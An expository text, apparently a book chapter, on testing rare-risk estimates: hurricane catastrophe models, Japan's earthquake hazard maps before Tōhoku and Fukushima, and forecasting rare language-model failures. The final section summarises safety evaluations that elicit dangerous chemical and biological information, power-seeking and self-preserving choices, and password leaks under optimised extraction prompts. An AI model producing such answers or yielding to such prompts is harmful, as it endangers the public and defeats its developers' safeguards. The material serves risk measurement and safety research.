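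Florida's state reinsurance fund handles disagreement between models by taking a weighted average. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) ranks six accepted models by the average yearly loss they predict for the fund and weights them, from lowest to highest, at 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5%. This keeps premiums stable when one vendor revises its model. But the model that predicts the highest loss has almost no influence on the result, even if it is correct.

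### Capital for the 200-year loss

The European Union's Solvency II directive, in force since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its losses over the next year with 99.5% probability, which means covering its 200-year loss. The rule applies to all the insurer's risks together, including its investments, so the required capital is not simply the 200-year hurricane loss. But an insurer with a lot of coastal property will depend heavily on a catastrophe model's estimate of that loss.

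European insurers can use a standard formula or, with their supervisor's approval, an internal model. Those that use an internal model must validate it regularly, which includes testing its results against experience, testing how sensitive the results are to the main assumptions, and assessing whether the data are accurate, complete and appropriate. These duties also apply to models bought from a vendor, so European insurers have less room than the Texas association to rely on somebody else's review.

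Actual losses are a weak test of a model's 200-year loss estimate. If the estimate is right, the chance of ten years without a larger loss is 95%. If the true return period is only 50 years, the chance is still 82%. Ten years without a larger loss are therefore almost no evidence that an insurer has enough capital. Pooling the experience of many insurers adds only limited evidence, because a single hurricane hits them all at once. Modelers therefore have to concentrate on validating the storms, winds and damage curves that go into the estimate.

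The rule also doesn't account for how large losses can get beyond its threshold. In the RMS results for Texas, the loss nearly doubles between the 250-year and the 1,000-year level, from $11.1 billion to $21.0 billion. Two insurers could meet a 1-in-200 rule equally well and have very different shortfalls in a worse year.

### Machine-learned components

Vendors now also have to account for their use of AI. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) raised the issue at a meeting on 3 January 2025. For that spring's reviews, it told Moody's to discuss its use of AI with the inspectors. The reports on CoreLogic (now Cotality), Impact Forecasting and Florida International University, which runs a public model, contain the same instruction.

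The November 2025 edition of the Commission's rules added two standards on AI. One covers AI used in the storm, damage and financial components, and requires vendors to document what each AI model is for, what data they collected, how they trained it and how they measured its effectiveness. The other covers AI used in software engineering, including the code it helps to write, and requires vendors to define prohibited uses, check the output for errors and name the people responsible.

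Outsiders will see only part of this. Every item in the standard on AI in the model's components is for inspection at the company, which is how the Commission handles trade secrets. But a separate rule requires a public technical description of the storm component, so outsiders should be able to find out there if the model uses a learned storm generator.

Researchers are already trying to build event sets with generative models, for example for UK windstorms. A learned event set would have to pass the same comparison with 125 years of landfalls as any other, but that comparison is weakest for the rarest storms, where a learned generator is also most doubtful. A network could produce the right number of Category 1 to 4 hurricanes but only a third as many Category 5 landfalls as it should, and three observed storms would be too few to reveal the error.

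The new standard requires "measures of effectiveness" but specifies no test on unseen extremes. Two methods already tried on weather models could serve as such tests. A vendor could retrain the generator without the strongest hurricanes, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet. To check frequencies, it could train the generator on 125 years of a much longer physics-based simulation, as Lancelin and colleagues did with 100 years of PlaSim.

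## The 2011 Tōhoku earthquake and tests of hazard maps

Earthquake hazard maps are produced by a chain of calculations much like the one in a hurricane catastrophe model, and governments use them to set building codes and plan coastal defences. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Tōhoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island, where the official hazard model included no earthquakes much above magnitude 8. Nearly 20,000 people died, most of them in the tsunami, and three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

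### From faults to a yearly probability

Fujiwara, Morikawa and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Japan*, describe the method behind the map, which most countries use in some form. Seismologists first list the sources that could produce earthquakes near a site. For each source they estimate how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur, and at what distance. A formula fitted to past recordings then gives the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than a chosen level a. Adding everything up gives the yearly rate of such shaking:

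$$\lambda(a)=\sum_i \nu_i\sum_{m,r}P_i(m,r)\,P(A>a\mid m,r)$$

Here ν is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i, P(m,r) is the share of them with magnitude m and distance r, and A is the shaking at the site. As with independent hurricanes, the chance of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − exp(−λt). Many maps show the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or a return period of 475 years.

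Earthquake rates usually follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The law sets no upper limit on magnitude, so modellers have to choose one. This invented example shows how that choice affects the estimated hazard for a coastal town.

| Magnitude | Yearly rate | Chance of damaging shaking | Chance of a tsunami above 10 m |
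|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0–7.9 | 0.09 | 1% | 0 |
| 8.0–8.9 | 0.009 | 10% | 1% |
| 9.0 and above | 0.001 | 80% | 80% |

With all three rows, damaging shaking occurs about once in 385 years and a tsunami above 10 m about once in 1,100 years. If the modellers cap magnitude at 8.9, the last row contributes nothing. The return period then rises to only about 560 years for the shaking, because smaller earthquakes also shake the town, but to about 11,000 years for the tsunami. A cap that has little effect on a map of shaking can therefore make an estimate of tsunami height far too low.

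### What the official model assumed

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, had divided the sea floor off Tōhoku into eight regions and looked in each for repeating earthquakes of similar size. It estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years, and a chance of about 7% or less of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Fukushima. The mappers added "background earthquakes" to cover those this list had missed. They capped these at magnitudes of 7.0 to 7.5, depending on the largest known event of that kind in each region. Fujiwara and colleagues, who worked on the maps, recall warnings that such caps might be too low, but many experts opposed setting them above the largest past event.

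The largest earthquake on record is a poor upper limit for future ones. If conditions are stable, a region with 400 years of records has an even chance of a larger earthquake in the next 400 years.

The model also assumed that the regions would not break together. This matters because an earthquake's magnitude depends on its seismic moment M₀, the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that breaks and the average distance it slips:

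$$m=\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\log_{10}M_0-9\right)$$

If rock has a typical stiffness of 40 gigapascals, a fault patch 100 km long and 50 km wide that slips 2 m produces a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. In 2011, the fault broke over an area of about 500 by 200 km and slipped 10 m on average, which gives a hundred times the seismic moment and a magnitude of 9.1. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, add that a tsunami's highest run-up on land is typically about twice the slip. That would be 4 m for the small patch and 20 m for the large one, while the sea walls along much of the coast were 10 m high.

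The absence of giant earthquakes from the record had also seemed to have a physical explanation, which later data contradicted. In 1980 two seismologists plotted the largest known earthquake at each subduction zone, where one plate slides beneath another. Magnitude 9 appeared only where young sea floor was sinking quickly, and the sea floor off Tōhoku is old. But magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and most zones had not had one since good instruments became available. In 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the maximum under the theory was about 8. The pattern disappeared once that earthquake and better data on plate motion were included.

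### Evidence outside the instrumental record

The Jōgan tsunami of 869 left sand far inland on the plains of Tōhoku. By 2001 geologists had estimated from such deposits that great tsunamis struck that coast every 800 to 1,100 years. *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* counts three large earthquakes in 3,000 years and notes that the mappers did not use this evidence. However, published estimates of the Jōgan earthquake's magnitude were around 8.3 or 8.4, so it was not clear evidence that a magnitude 9 earthquake could happen there.

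Plate motion was a stronger hint. The plates off Tōhoku converge by about 8 cm a year. If half of that motion builds up as strain and the rest occurs without earthquakes, enough strain for 10 m of slip accumulates in 250 years, and something has to release it. Many seismologists had assumed that most of the motion occurred without earthquakes, because the known earthquakes accounted for so little of it. Satellite measurements in the decade before 2011 showed strain building up much faster than this assumption allowed.

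In *Tohoku earthquake*, Kagan and Jackson (2011) use this reasoning to estimate the upper magnitude. They calculate how large the biggest earthquakes must be for all earthquakes together to match the plate motion, and get 9.0 to 9.7 for every major subduction zone. They expect a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tōhoku about every 350 years. For the zone from Japan to Kamchatka, the 1977–2010 earthquake catalogue alone gave only a lower limit of 8.2 for the upper magnitude.

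Their paper appeared after the earthquake, but related estimates of magnitude 8.5 to 9.6 had already been published. Applying them to Tōhoku required assuming that subduction zones are alike, much as a weather model may use data from storms elsewhere to forecast rain in Dubai. The method is also imprecise, since doubling one uncertain input, such as the width of the fault zone, changes the upper magnitude by about 0.6.

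### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), built it on a site that was originally 30 to 35 m above the sea. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, an inquiry by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the company cut the ground for the first four reactors down to 10 m, mainly because pumping cooling water would be cheaper. The original design was based on the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port 50 km away. TEPCO later revised its tsunami estimate several times.

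| Year | Basis | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 wave from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Standard method of Japan's civil engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m at the shore, up to 15.7 m on land |
| 2008 | Model of the Jōgan earthquake | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer data on tides and sea floor | 6.1 m |

The standard method prescribed which earthquakes to simulate, and it included none in the trench facing the plant because none was on record there. TEPCO's engineers dropped that restriction in their first calculation of 2008, because the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had concluded in 2002 that a tsunami-producing earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. They took the source of an 1896 earthquake, more than 100 km to the north, and simulated it as if it were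 off the coast of Fukushima.

TEPCO raised some pumps after the tsunami estimates of 2002 and 2009 but did not act on those of 2008. Its staff later told a National Research Council committee that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that neither the government nor the civil engineers assumed a large source there, and that the Jōgan source needed more study. The committee's report, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), called the lack of urgency "puzzling" because the company was acting on new information about shaking at the same time. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) draws on the later criminal investigation and trials, which revealed that the company's management had put off tsunami measures.

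In 2006 TEPCO had also tried a probabilistic calculation, which estimated the annual probability of a tsunami above 10 m at between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The company did not treat this as the real frequency. If such tsunamis occurred once every 1,000 years on average, the chance of at least one during 40 years of operation would have been about 4%, instead of at most 0.04%.

On 11 March, sea walls designed for 5.5 m held back the first wave, which was 4 to 5 m high. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* describes how a second wave, about ten minutes later, reached a run-up height of 14–15 m and flooded the buildings. Five of the six reactors lost all alternating-current power, and three of those also lost battery power. The 2008 calculation came very close to the actual height, but it was based on a far smaller earthquake, so the match was partly luck.

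The Onagawa plant, much nearer the epicentre, was hit by a 13 m tsunami. The design tsunami for its first reactor, based on the same kind of historical search, had been only 2 to 3 m. The plant survived because its main buildings stood at 14.8 m, well above that estimate.

### Whether one earthquake can refute a map

Stein and colleagues argue that hazard maps also failed in other earthquakes. Those in Wenchuan, China (2008), and Haiti (2010) struck places mapped as relatively safe, and shaking at Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 exceeded what the map predicted for the next 10,000 years. They also argue that mapmakers' preconceptions often determine the result, and that governments adopted the method before anyone had tested it rigorously.

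They write that Japan's map gave less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years to the shaking that occurred, which was strong enough to damage well-built structures. That figure cannot be right for the whole coast. Fujiwara and colleagues report that in Miyagi the map showed shaking this strong at the level with a 2% chance in 50 years, which implies at least a 1.2% chance in 30 years. They also report that the map covered most of the shaking that instruments recorded there. The map's estimates were clearly too low further south, in Fukushima and northern Ibaraki.

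*Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard* (Hanks, Beroza and Toda, 2012) responds to an opinion piece by Stein and his co-authors, which had repeated Geller's observation that Japan's deadly earthquakes since 1979 had all struck places with relatively low mapped probabilities. Hanks and colleagues object that this confuses where earthquakes occur with how often a site experiences strong shaking. The objection has force. Suppose high-hazard zones cover 5% of a country and a site there is five times as likely to be shaken as one elsewhere. Even if the map is perfect, 79% of the shaken sites will lie in the low-hazard area, because it is so much larger.

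Iervolino (2013), in *Probabilities and Fallacies*, argues that individual earthquakes cannot validate a hazard map. Critics also pick their cases after the event, as in the forecaster's dilemma, and Stein and colleagues admit that this biases the comparison against the maps. Even if 200 coastal plants each had a flood risk of one in 100,000 per year, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one flooding within 50 years.

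The official model assigned zero probability to a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tōhoku, so a single one was enough to show that this part of the model was wrong, whether or not the shaking map was. Fujiwara and colleagues added earthquakes of the 2011 type to the model, with an average interval of 600 years, and calculated that the probability of one within 30 years, as of January 2011, was about 15%.

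### How many sites and years a test needs

When a map gives some level of shaking a probability above zero, the dispute is about whether there is enough data to test the map. For example, a map might state a return period of 475 years for shaking that really recurs every 100 years. The chance of seeing that shaking at one site over 50 years is 10% if the map is right and 39% if the true return period is 100 years. Seeing it once therefore raises the odds of the 100-year period relative to the 475-year period by a factor of only about four.

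With several independent sites, we can count exceedances and reject the map if there are too many. Over 920 site-years, we would expect an average of 1.9 exceedances if the map were correct and 9.2 at the true rate. If we reject the map at five or more, we wrongly reject a correct map 5% of the time and correctly reject the faulty one 95% of the time. Collecting 920 site-years takes 40 years with 23 independent sites, or ten years with 92.

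Real sites are not independent. If the same earthquakes always shake them in groups of ten, the test needs 230 sites for 40 years. Smaller errors are much harder to find. Detecting that a return period is 300 years instead of the stated 475 would take roughly 20,000 independent site-years. For a level of shaking with a stated return period of 10,000 years, typical of nuclear design, detecting even an error as large as the one in the first example would take about 19,000 independent site-years.

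These numbers support Stein and colleagues on the hazard level used for ordinary buildings, where tests can reveal gross errors within a working lifetime, so there is little excuse for not testing. They support the critics on the level that matters for a nuclear plant, where a national network cannot settle the question. A contribution to *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024) illustrates the limits of testing, describing formal tests of three Italian national hazard studies against about fifty years of recorded shaking, in which apparently different maps were hard to tell apart.

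The choice of score matters as well. Stein and colleagues propose averaging the squared difference between the strongest shaking observed at each place, x, and the mapped value, p, then comparing the result with that of a reference map r, for example one with the same hazard everywhere:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\sum_i(x_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-r_i)^2}$$

The squared error is simple, but it penalises a correct map. A map of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded should lie above the observed maximum at 90% of sites, whereas the squared error is lowest when the mapped values are near the average maximum. *Comparing the Performance of Japan’s Earthquake Hazard Maps* applied both measures to a 510-year record of shaking. Uniform and randomised maps did better than the official maps on the share of sites exceeded, but worse on squared error. The official maps seem to have captured which places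 shake harder while getting the overall level wrong.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

Testing a hazard map against past earthquakes favours the map, because its makers knew about them. Testing a forecast against later earthquakes avoids this bias. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield, California, roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that the next would strike before 1993, but it came in 2004. This failure counts against the idea that a fault segment produces similar earthquakes at fairly regular intervals. Much of the Japanese assessment relied on the same idea.

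The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, organises such tests on a larger scale. Researchers submit the number of earthquakes they expect in each cell of a grid of places and magnitudes, and the project scores these forecasts against later earthquakes. A common score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes in a cell and n occur, the cell contributes

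$$n\ln\lambda-\lambda-\ln n!$$

Where one earthquake occurs, a forecast of 0.02 scores about 1.4 higher than a forecast of 0.005. A forecast of zero scores minus infinity, so if a model has a hard maximum magnitude, a single earthquake above it gives the whole model that score.

These tests work best for moderate earthquakes. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above are about 10,000 times as common as those of magnitude 9 and above, so a forecast can do well on moderate earthquakes even if its maximum magnitude is badly wrong. Pooling data from the world's subduction zones helps somewhat. Kagan and Jackson calculate that about five magnitude 9 earthquakes should occur per century, and five did, but this compared the calculation with past earthquakes. Testing it on future ones would mean waiting about 20 years for each event.

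### Rocks that have not fallen

Tsunami deposits can show that a hazard estimate is too low. To find estimates that are too high, geologists look for precariously balanced boulders that strong shaking would topple. They work out how much shaking each boulder could withstand and estimate how long it has stood, for instance from isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. A boulder can stand for thousands of years, far longer than any instrumental record. Suppose one has been balanced for 10,000 years, and the map gives shaking strong enough to topple it a return period of 2,000 years. If the map were right, the chance that the boulder would still be standing is exp(−5), or 0.7%, so the map probably overstates the hazard at that site.

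However, geologists can only study boulders that survived. If the map is right at 150 independent sites, one boulder would be expected to survive by luck, so geologists also have to consider places where similar boulders could have stood but none remain. A boulder's age can also be misleading, because it may have been exposed for 10,000 years but precarious for only the last 2,000, after the soil supporting it washed away. Its chance of surviving would then be 37%, and it would provide hardly any evidence against the map.

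## Forecasting a language model's rarest failures

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly picking the next word or part of a word. A hazard map can take decades to test because strong earthquakes rarely strike any one place, but testers can send a language model a million questions before its release. However, users send such models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so a failure that never occurred in testing can still happen daily.

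### The rule of three

Suppose testers send n independent queries and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By this rule of three, a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail as often as once in 1,000 queries, and one that passes a million could still fail three times in a million. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 3,000 failures. Testers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure per billion queries.

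*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran into this limit with school-level mathematics problems. Some models made no mistakes on some types of problem in an evaluation of a million cases, yet the upper bound on their failure rate was still 5.3 in a million. This exceeds three in a million because it comes from a two-sided 99% interval.

Engineers of life-critical software have met the same limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

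Butler and Finelli also asked whether extrapolation could shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its bugs, and the logarithm of the rate roughly followed a straight line. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

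Language models are easier to test than flight controls, since testers can run many queries at once. But a test query takes about as much computing as a real one, and a person or program must also judge the answer. Testing as many queries as users send would therefore cost at least as much as running the service.

Even the largest current tests are too small to catch the rarest failures reliably. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has a new model write another. The predicted rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of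 appearing in a run of a million.

### Learning from near misses

A test that records only success or failure provides little information when every answer is a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. A language model usually picks its words at random according to calculated probabilities, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a specified unwanted behaviour, in this case one in 10,000.

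The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each. For the top score among 1,000 queries, this share is about one in 1,000.
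4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

The last step gives

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

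| Number of queries | Power of ten | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. A line through the ordinary logarithms would reach 1% at 10,000 queries and 100% at 100,000, then exceed 100%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Using it means assuming that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, with a shape parameter ξ of zero. Jones and colleagues support this choice partly by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the average error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing used.

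The worst single query is not the only danger. The chance of at least one harmful answer among n queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one elicits the behavior is 63%, even though each query alone is very unlikely to. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this aggregate risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

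### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues then used four models' word probabilities to calculate how likely each model was to answer each request with one fixed harmful sentence, without sampling any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the actual highest probability.

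The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates matter more here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome was below 0.02.

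Fitting only the tail helped most in forecasting how many queries would exceed a threshold that no test query had reached. Its average error on this task was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. A curve fitted to all the scores mostly reflects ordinary queries, and a small error in its tail produces a large error in the estimated frequency.

A fixed sentence is just one of many ways a model can give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

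They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But on questions where no instruction in the test set had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was therefore small in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

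None of these experiments extended a forecast by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would require millions of queries or more. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extend the forecast by six orders of magnitude.

### Where the straight line fails

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast assumes that the logarithm of the share keeps falling in a straight line up to the scale of deployment, and that the test set contains the kinds of query that will cause the highest scores.

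The first assumption is hard to check with ten points. In the example above, the line gives 1.7% among 100,000 queries. The same two starting points would give about 17% if the scores' ξ were 0.2 instead of zero, and about 0.2% if it were −0.2.

Even when the tail is exactly straight, the forecast tends to be slightly too high. It assumes that about one query in 1,000 will exceed the highest of 1,000 test scores, but the actual rate, averaged on a log scale, is about one in 1,800. Fitting the line through points placed this way makes the forecast rise too fast with the number of queries. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

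If the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of query, the error goes the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately persuasive attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% contained text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model reveal it. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised ones, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary attempts. Rainfall records have the same problem when they include few downpours from the process that produces the largest ones.

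Forecasts can also fail on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), they measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

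These errors show the risk of small test sets more than they refute the method. Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 queries, and choosing each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. In a separate analysis of WildChat prompts that used a similar score, the forecast was on average too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000, probably because the scores levelled off near an upper limit while the forecast line kept rising. Larger test sets therefore removed the underestimate but did not make the forecast reliable.

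Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same forecasting method on different behaviour and smaller models. They did not repeat the original experiment on dangerous substances, because doing so would have required releasing material that people could misuse.

### Training a model to suit its forecaster

If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only common queries can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, compare it with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared difference. A penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary answers.

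In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the same model to reveal the password less often reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform well.

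A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2, which left the typical error at a little over half its original size. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the researchers had kept out of training.

Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast could also hide risk, and an early version of the method made the model more dangerous. Training can correct a forecast that is too low by raising the test scores to match the worst case. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and always split the prompts in the same way, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising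 a prompt's risk. With this safeguard, the highest probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Another failure was harder to see in the scores. In the first runs on real prompts, the penalty for changing ordinary answers covered the wrong part of the reply. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of up to 560, but the models had stopped working, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

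The score in the password game covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could also learn to reveal the password later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, 388 replies revealed the password, 170 of them only after the first word. After training, none did. By the rule of three, the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 0.04%.

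These checks make hidden leaks in the password game unlikely, but a password is easy to recognise. For behaviour such as deception, the score may miss some harmful answers, and training could then produce a neat line that describes the wrong quantity. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend auditing trained models with measurements not used in training. They tested their method only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training, so a more accurate forecast does not show that the model is predictable on other kinds.

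### Sampling from an unsafe version

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a tester who samples 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a model altered to give harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration. The climate method AI+RES similarly clones simulations that look likely to produce an extreme and reduces their weight.

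Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by steering. They measure how the network's internal activity differs, on average, between harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of this difference while the model writes. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether each answer x is harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). The estimate from k answers is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

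Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten, with every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the tester sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

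In practice the weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate noisier. To limit this variation, Angell and colleagues mix the unsafe version with the original, or use it to generate only the first words of each answer. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method's estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the original model can give two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind in a tenth of its answers but the second only once in a million. An estimate from 500 answers will then almost always be about half the true value. Very occasionally, an answer of the second kind will appear with a weight of 100 and push the estimate to about 20%, a thousand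 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat this as the central problem. They also note that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their unsafe version, and that these may be hard to obtain for very rare failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead change the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, and check for signs that a few answers dominate the estimate.

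They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. In tests on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of 16 of the established probability. These are strong results, but the events were artificial, such as the appearance of particular words, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters.

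The choice of method should depend on whether it tends to guess too high or too low, as well as on its typical error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small networks and found that some returned zero because they never found an input that triggered the event. Another tended to overestimate, which made it less accurate overall but the best choice when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A safety team may reasonably prefer a method that usually overestimates.

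Importance sampling also has practical drawbacks. The steering method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues also gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table compares these samples with a single answer per request, built by choosing the model's most likely word at each step.

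| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look similarly safe when judged on one answer, but their safety differs widely when judged on 10,000. This difference matters because a determined person can ask the same question many times.

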